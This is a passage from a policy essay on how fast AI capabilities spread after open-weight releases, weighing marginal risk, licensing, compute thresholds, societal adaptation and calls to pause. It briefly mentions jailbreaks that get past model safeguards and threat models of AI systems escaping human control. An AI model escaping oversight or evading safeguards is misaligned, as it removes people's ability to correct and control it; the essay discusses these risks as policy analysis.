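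Most of these benefits remain even if open models lag far behind the best closed ones. A hospital that wants to keep its records private may be content with a model a year behind the best. But defenders against hacking need a model roughly as good as the attacker's, so open weights help both defenders and attackers most when the lag is short.

### Marginal risk

How much harm an open release adds depends on what people could do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this the centre of the debate in 2024 with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen, for instance, that alone is little evidence of marginal risk, because a library may explain it as well.

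Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research was too thin to establish the marginal risk. That conclusion covered only the models of 2023, but the method is still in use. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, partly on how far they take a user beyond tools that are already widely available.

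The speed of spread enters through the comparison. Suppose a release makes a dangerous ability available now, and somebody else would have made it available in *L* months anyway. If misuse of the ability does harm at a rate *h*(*t*), the release adds

*M* = ∫₀ᴸ *h*(*t*) d*t*

If harm occurs at a constant rate *h*, a release *L* months ahead of its equivalent adds *h* × *L* of harm, so a one-month lead adds a twelfth as much as a one-year lead. If defenders gradually fix the weaknesses, most of the harm comes early, and even a short lead can do serious harm. Blocking a release for *L* months also delays its good uses by only *L* months.

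People who expect fast spread therefore tend to see each release as nearly harmless. But *L* depends on what a policy covers. If one government blocks one company, *L* is the wait for the next open release from anyone, which in 2026 might be weeks. If the major powers agreed to test every strong model before release, *L* could be much longer, because no one would be about to release an unrestricted equivalent. So a low marginal risk for one release does not show that a general rule would achieve little. Also, if ten companies in succession each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, each release adds little risk, but the ten together may add a great deal.

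### The 2026 dispute over a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July forced the Trump administration to take a position. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered procurement limits, security warnings and other ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were under consideration.

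Nearly 200 startups told the administration in a letter that they relied on Chinese open models. Granados Hernández and Hoerr report for CEPA that Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle predicted a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. In the joint letter that followed on 24 July, the signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models fail too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique and asked for narrow remedies against unlawful copying.

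None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so it gains when there are more models. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed within days, and the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

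OpenAI's signature surprised people because the company had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and about distillation. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national system to evaluate new models quickly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on 23 July that the company believed in access, though Fortune (2026) noted that he did not directly oppose a ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The letter opposed only "premature" restrictions, so OpenAI could sign it and still want some restrictions.

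Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied in a statement that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He thought banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, since few criminals operate as legitimate businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deliver.

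*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November, officials were considering the milder step of making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

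Beijing could end the supply of Chinese open-weight models before Washington does. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance them. Uren expects the government to grow uncomfortable with the publication of hacking tools that anyone can use. If it then restricts releases, a capability might still reach Chinese laboratories within months but take much longer to reach everyone else.

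### Catching up without American help

The case against denial holds only if followers can soon match a capability without the leader's chips or models. That has not been tested so far, because Chinese developers have had both. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on export-controlled Nvidia chips and on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If Amodei is right that leaks like these keep the lag short, Graylin and Rosenwasser have wrongly concluded that denial is impossible when the current policy is only leaky.

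Some evidence also supports their side. Ball, who is not fond of open weights, did not think distillation could explain how well Kimi K3 performs. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and expects it to matter less as training methods change. Uren cites both in arguing that copying is only part of the explanation.

This disagreement also affects how to judge an order like the one in June. If distillation matters a great deal, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners for a year would have denied Chinese developers a model to train on as well as a product to use, provided they could not get in through fake accounts. A year-long order would have driven away customers and hardly slowed anyone if distillation matters little. The June order lasted eighteen days, which was too short to show which view is right.

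Even complete denial would only delay when a developer reaches a given capability, though perhaps for a long time. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would reach that capability about 21 months after the leader. For the delay to be only a few months, the best-equipped Chinese laboratories must have far more than an eleventh of the leader's compute or improve their algorithms much faster than fourfold a year.

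## The case for licensing and restricted release

Supporters of licensing want to delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities by controlling what domestic AI companies may release. Even a few months' delay is useful if governments use the time to prepare. They reason that nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet, and that its abilities then quickly reach criminals and hostile governments. A regulator who wants to keep a dangerous ability from these groups has to act before the release.

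A licence is official permission to release a model or, in stricter proposals, to train one. Restricted release means the developer keeps the weights private and lets only selected users access the model, as Anthropic did when it gave chosen defenders access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing.

### The 2023 argument

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons to regulate the most capable models before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may miss them in testing. Determined users can get around the safeguards. Models also spread, because running a trained model costs far less than making one, so many more people can misuse it than could have built it.

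Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of AI capabilities spreading through released or leaked models and through independent reproduction. When Nvidia published StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, anyone could use it immediately. When Meta shared its LLaMA language model with approved researchers, users leaked the weights within about a week. Independent reproduction took much longer. DeepMind needed about seven months to build Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, and a group of researchers needed about two years to match DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers generally reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years.

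A licence can slow the spread of a model by stopping the company from publishing its weights. Outsiders could still reproduce the model, but that takes longer than downloading it.

Anderljung and colleagues considered two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, with tests before a company may sell the product. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. They argued that if tests found severe risks that safeguards could not reliably reduce, the developer should keep the model off the market and consider deleting it. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted it only for the most dangerous AI work.

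They also explicitly assumed that training a highly capable model would keep requiring large resources, an assumption that matters more now than it did then. They wrote that if millions of people could train such a model, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) put the argument in terms of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected the great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Terrorists and small pariah states are harder to deter, so the three proposed limiting what those groups can obtain, much as governments do with the ingredients of nuclear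 and chemical weapons.

The proposal has three parts. One is compute security, which means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips are still in place. The chips could also report their location and shut down if somebody moved them to a forbidden country.

Information security protects the weights and the research behind them. Companies would give fewer employees access to the weights and screen new employees more thoroughly, with government help. Countries would also agree never to publish the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist, because such a model would be "irreversibly proliferated" once public.

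AI security covers the safeguards in a model and in the service around it. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, verify the identity of researchers who need access to hazardous knowledge, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. The government would have to test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified.

Hendrycks and colleagues would license chip sales but hesitate to license models, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers partly liable by default when somebody uses their models to cause great harm, so that companies have a reason to keep improving their safeguards. Liability works better for closed models, because a developer that has published its weights cannot improve the safeguards in copies other people hold. A foreign developer may also be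 out of the courts' reach.

They also don't try to keep the technology from China. They think securing American laboratories against a superpower could take years and would drive out foreign researchers the laboratories need. So their plan depends on Chinese developers not publishing dangerous models. They expect Beijing to see that this is in its own interest, as Washington and Moscow both saw when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

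The comparison with nuclear material rests on a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. Toner rejects the comparison because the compute required for any given ability can fall steadily even when the correlation is close.

### Binding tests

Anthropic used to support only laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that Mythos Preview had shown the risks were real, and compared advanced models to aircraft, which regulators must certify before they fly.

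Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

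Anthropic's detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more cautious than the essay. It offers several options for stopping unsafe models and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter one. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review the latest one. An agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

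Those remedies suit closed models. An open-weight model needs its own test before the developer publishes it, because a review twice a year could easily come too late.

OpenAI's rival proposal would require CAISI to do an evaluation before each release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

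### The American review framework

The US government adopted a voluntary policy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told officials to create a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

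An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order expressly rules out its use to create a mandatory licence. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models.

Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but were still keeping it secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, and that it defines neither condition clearly. Officials told the companies that the framework might later cover open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* for the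 Daily Signal.

The framework is backwards by the logic of licensing, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 from all its users in one night. The framework makes more sense as an early warning. Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed models, so officials who test those models learn what open ones may be able to do some months later.

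Critics with different views on regulation dislike the secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

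### Laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks, even if the model's weights are open. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market.

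American states mostly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, developers must publish their safety procedures and a report on each powerful new model before releasing it. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if urgent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

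A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would go further, requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill counts publishing an open-source system as deployment, so it would apply to open releases too. That makes it the closest of these measures to the licence that Anderljung and colleagues described.

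The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, relies on audits and emergency powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The bill would also stop states from adding obligations like those California and New York impose. In September it was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

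The faster AI capabilities spread, the less the FRONTIER Act's emergency power could do. Under the Act, a model's help with weapons counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once a foreign developer published a model equivalent to an American one, the Secretary could no longer suspend the American model on that ground.

### The two speeds

Licensing makes sense only if a capability spreads quickly after release and slowly without a release. If it spread slowly after release, regulators could wait for signs of harm and then act. If developers outside the regulator's reach could reproduce it quickly on their own, refusing a licence would change little.

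Few people dispute that open weights spread fast after release. But the evidence on how long others take to reproduce a capability has moved against licensing. Anderljung and colleagues estimated one to two years in 2023, while most current estimates are between three and eight months.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January that can build working exploits unaided, and a regulator forbids it to publish the weights. A foreign developer that needs no licence is four months behind and publishes its models as soon as they are ready. Anyone can then download a model with the same ability in May, so the ban has delayed public access by four months. If the foreign developer is two years behind, the delay is two years.

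The value of that time depends on how long defenders need. Suppose they start in January and need *D* months to fix the weaknesses, and a foreign equivalent appears after *L* months. The public is then exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is larger.

| Time defenders need | Exposure if the company publishes in January | Exposure after a refusal, rival 4 months behind | Exposure after a refusal, rival 24 months behind |
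|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | None |
| 30 months | 30 months | 26 months | 6 months |

A four-month delay is enough if defenders only have to patch some widely used software. It helps much less if they have to replace old equipment in power stations or develop a vaccine.

The table assumes that somebody warns the defenders in January. If officials keep the test results secret and the defenders start work only when the foreign model appears, the defenders are exposed for as long as they would have been without a licence. Early access for trusted partners is therefore an important part of the American framework, even though the framework cannot stop a release.

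The four months could also turn out longer if a foreign developer decides not to publish its model, or if followers depend heavily on distillation, because keeping the American model from the public would then slow them down. Theft would shorten that time, which is why both Anderljung and colleagues and Anthropic want security rules for unreleased models.

A review also takes up a larger share of a developer's lead when the lag is short. A 30-day review takes up a quarter of a four-month lead, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have taken up three quarters. Ninety days is only an eighth of a 24-month lead. The company can train its next model during the review, but developers increasingly use their newest models for research, and Axios reported that the framework limits employees' access to the model under review, which may slow that work. So somebody who expects fast reproduction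 should expect a licence to achieve less and to take up more of the lead.

### Compute thresholds

Most of these rules use training compute to decide which models they cover. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a regulator can apply the rule without first judging how dangerous the model is. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold because it was probably more than anyone had used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill use the same number.

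As algorithms improve, developers can gradually train dangerous models with less compute, until they need less than such a threshold. The time this takes is ln(*k*)/ln(*e*), the same formula as for a follower's wait, where *k* is now the original training compute divided by the threshold.

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train, and the threshold is 10²⁶. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reproduce the ability while staying below the threshold after 25 months. This would take 20 months if efficiency quadruples each year and 12 months if it improves tenfold. A threshold of 10²⁵ doubles those times. An ability that first appears just above the threshold can be reproduced below it almost immediately.

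A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. At a fourfold annual improvement, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is less compute than GPT-4 took in 2023. The rule would then cover many more developers, including some with modest budgets. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator only raise the threshold. That suits a law aimed at the best models at the time, since their training runs keep growing, but a law meant to contain a particular danger needs a threshold that falls.

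Financial thresholds add another gap. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous ability would be exempt. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. But a regulator would then have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied to it, a difficulty that compute thresholds avoid.

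### Whether licensing binds only the compliant

The most common objection is that only law-abiding developers apply for licences. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the American framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Strict domestic licensing could even help Chinese developers by removing American open-weight competitors from the market. Companies might also move abroad, a risk that Anderljung and colleagues took seriously.

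Supporters of licensing responded to the concern that companies would move abroad by proposing that countries regulate the models used there, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company that wanted American or European customers would then have to pass the same tests as a domestic one. This could work for businesses, which have to obey the law, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

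Another reply is that a licence can be useful even if it is temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure to give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile medical equipment. Anthropic likewise expects hacking abilities to spread well beyond the companies its proposal would regulate, and devotes half of the proposal to defences. This reply is sound where defenders can use the time, but given today's lags, it supports a short embargo better than an elaborate licensing system.

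Agreement with other governments could lengthen the delay. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their safety tests and deny advanced chips to countries outside their coalition. China would presumably start outside it, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the tests alone would add little delay. His plan depends on the chip controls to delay Chinese models. If those controls produced the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, a licence would become much more valuable.

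Hendrycks and colleagues would instead bring China into a narrow agreement against publishing the most dangerous weights. The United States and China have received about four fifths of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so if both complied, comparable weights could not be published until a developer in another country caught up. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can see when a model is published. But a single violation or leak would end the delay for that model's abilities.

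## The case for preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Chip controls and licences can at best delay the spread of a given capability, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. Some researchers therefore want governments to plan for the day when anyone can have it, and to use the time before then to build defences.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

In April 2025, Toner accepted most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agreed that AI is getting better at coding and science, that those skills could help people hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that society cannot reliably stop them today. She rejected only the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent nearly everyone from obtaining such models, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had recently proposed.

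Toner objects that as the cost of reproducing a capability falls, a government that wants to contain it has to watch more and more people, like the inspectors in her uranium comparison. Its controls therefore become more intrusive and less effective. But she also thinks many defenders of open models stop too early, because they show that containment would fail but don't address the danger that remains.

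Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but most attackers cannot do it yet. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into common security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. To protect against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, and build vaccine factories that can expand quickly. Toner calls these lists a sketch because she is not an expert in either field. Many of the measures need no AI, so her plan does not depend on good models beating bad ones.

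A government can lengthen the buffer at either end. It can delay the date when the ability becomes widely available, and Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private. It can also find out sooner that the ability is coming, using the uplift trials that AI companies run to measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a pathogen. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

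She is less opposed to delay than the title of her essay suggests. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders some time, which is close to her own position.

Toner's claim is about people misusing AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience of that. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Even with only one threat, the buffer could disappear without warning if somebody found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

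### Reducing harm after a model has spread

A year before Toner's essay, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set out what such preparation could involve. It distinguishes measures that change what models can do or who gets them, such as filters and licences, from adaptation, which takes the models and their spread as given and reduces the harm. The distinction comes from climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

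Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to harm into five stages: somebody develops the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can act on the last three. Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid. Governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups, which makes an attempt less likely (the paper calls this avoidance). Grid operators can use AI to find and patch weaknesses, so that an attempt fails (defence). If an attack succeeds, backup power in hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid limit the damage (remedy).

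Remedies that limit the harm from an attack are useful even when nobody knows how fast a capability will spread. A backup generator can keep a hospital running after a cyberattack cuts its power, whichever AI model the attacker used and whichever flaw the model found, so the hospital can install one without waiting for a forecast.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter companion essay, gives road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks partly to seat belts, speed limits and drink-driving laws. This suggests that adaptation can eventually work, but cars had been killing people for decades by then. Bernardi and colleagues add that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm, and they admit that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They therefore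 also want companies to release frontier models in stages.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on buying time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. A new method has to become a product, and then people and firms have to reorganise their work around it. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

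This explains why a model that anyone can download today may take many years to change hospitals or law firms. Slow adoption also gives people time to notice accidents before AI is making many important decisions. It does not explain why misuse would be slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim it does. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can skip organisational adoption. They were responding to Thompson (2026), who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* found their view of the economy convincing but was far more worried about hacking and biological weapons.

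Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misusing AI to do harm takes more than a model. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. A fraudulent email has to get past the spam filter, the browser's warnings and the person reading it. Defenders can act at each of these points. Narayanan and Kapoor think the model itself is a poor place to stop an attack, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief.

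Kapoor and Narayanan also think AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made nuclear nonproliferation at least partly enforceable. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. With AI, they argue, the main techniques are public and rivals can match the frontier within months. A supporter of export controls would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck, but this argument is stronger for the moving frontier than for a fixed capability. Kapoor and Narayanan treat chip controls as a modest and debatable way to keep a national lead, and a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

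Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about what a government will do when containment starts to fail. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did all three. A government committed to containment might go on to restrict open weights, paid access to closed models and even the movement of researchers. American officials once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan accept, though, that restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run, and that voluntary tests before release could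 give defenders more time.

Their main historical evidence comes from software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download them, they became mostly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But fuzzers only find flaws, while the models CAISI tested in 2026 could also turn known flaws into attacks. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, acknowledged that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will shift the advantage to attackers, and want urgent action, still aimed at specific risks such as this one.

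The two arguments could therefore fail independently. Toner's plan requires a lag long enough to get something done, so a lag of a few weeks would badly damage it even if biological weapons remained hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that causing harm takes more than access to a model. It could still hold if the lag were very short, but not if a model supplied the practical skill a would-be attacker lacks.

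### Twelve months of work and a five-month buffer

Suppose a frontier model shows a dangerous ability in January, anyone can download an equivalent model in June, and a defence takes 12 months to install. Defenders who start in January finish the following January, so the public is exposed for seven months. If someone forecasts the ability six months before it appears and defenders start then, they finish in July and the public is exposed for one month.

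If *D* is the months of work, *L* the buffer and *F* the months of forecast, the exposure is *D* − *L* − *F*, or zero if that is negative. A month of forecasting therefore reduces exposure as much as a month of delay. Forecasting also restricts nobody, though it helps only if defenders believe the forecast and act on it.

Many defences protect people even when only partly complete. If defenders secure a thousand water utilities at a steady pace over the 12 months, some are safe by June. Each utility is then exposed for an average of (*D* − *L* − *F*)²/2*D*.

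| When defenders start | Utilities secured when the ability spreads | Time until all are secure | Average exposure per utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after the ability appears | 17% | 10 months | 4.2 months |
| When it appears | 42% | 7 months | 2 months |
| Six months before, on a forecast | 92% | 1 month | About a day |

Because of the square, six months of warning cuts the average exposure about fiftyfold. A three-month wait for budget approval doubles it. A vaccine is different because it protects nobody until it is ready, so only the time to completion matters.

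The 12-month figure is the least certain number in the example. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think a few weeks' head start might have been enough against Mythos, because companies such as Mozilla could patch their own code in that time. They expect biological defences to take so long that governments must begin before the dangerous model exists. A five-month buffer would be more than enough time to patch a web browser, but it would be nearly useless for developing a new vaccine.

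A forecast can also be wrong, in which case the money spent on defence is wasted unless the defence is useful anyway. DNA screening would still be useful, because it also stops people who don't use AI.

Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same open model can be acceptable or unacceptable to release, depending on how resilient society is at the time. A developer in the example could therefore hold back a model in June and publish it once the utilities were secure, but this would work only if other developers also waited.

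### Slow institutions and simultaneous threats

All this assumes that defenders start preparing when somebody warns them. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes airport computers that still run Windows XP because other software depends on it. An automated attacker can act without waiting for a committee's approval. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) compares a three-hour attack with the weeks that government bodies take to deploy a new detection rule.

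Hospitals, ports and water companies are especially vulnerable, according to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026). They cannot match what banks pay security staff, and security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied market. Until now, many have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce, and AI makes them less scarce. The imbalance between attack and defence may be worse in biology. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that using AI to design and release a weapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population.

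Events since Toner's own forecast support the objection and suggest that forecasts do not make governments act faster. In April 2025, she announced that the buffer for AI-assisted pathogens had begun. Fifteen months later, Leicht and Phillips-Robins were still urging the United States to prepare, with measures such as DNA screening, pathogen surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, replies that defenders have advantages too. He points out that they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He adds that the most skilled attackers could already break into any organisation they chose, so AI adds less to what they can do. This argument is persuasive for a large software company, but it offers little reassurance to an airport, which cannot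 rewrite the programs it depends on, or to a hospital that skilled attackers used to ignore.

Ee and Kraprayoon's more practical reply is to avoid relying on slow institutions to defend themselves. Cloud companies and outside security firms already protect thousands of customers and could add AI tools for all of them at once. Governments could pay for tools that suit the neediest organisations and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching for hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models lag by about eight months, which would cut the seven months of exposure in the example to four. They warn against wasting this time, as China did when it kept Covid out for two years but left many elderly people unvaccinated before reopening. OpenAI has adopted a similar idea, a limited "defender's window",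 in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026).

Simultaneous threats are harder to answer. If the same engineers must install two 12-month defences one after the other, and both abilities spread after five months, the second defence is 19 months late. Six months of forecasting still leaves it 13 months late. Separate teams can work on hacking and biology, and backup power or a good recovery plan helps against many kinds of attack, but specialists are scarce. By late October 2026 hacking alone had put emergency responders under strain, according to a report cited by Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

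Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and companies to work together, and that the American government is bad at this. They think this is why a ban looks attractive. They would rather fix the government, because a society that relied on containment would have little protection once a leak or a cheaper training method defeated it. Toner also thinks that using the time before each capability spreads is a better bet than restricting access, though it may not be enough. Their reasoning is sound against a policy that delays the spread by only a few months, which is too short to build a defence that takes years. It is weaker against slowing frontier development itself, which could space out new threats.

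## The case for a pause

Licensing and adaptation are both ways to manage risks while developers keep building stronger models. Advocates of a pause want developers to stop until people know how to handle the dangerous abilities that stronger models could have. They mainly fear an AI system that nobody can control, which would be dangerous whichever country built it.

The idea first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. A draft treaty that November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning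 AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories soon afterwards.

In 2026, people inside the AI companies took up a milder version of a pause. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not ask for a stop. "Pacing" means going more slowly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*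 (2026) that he still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

### One company, one country or a treaty

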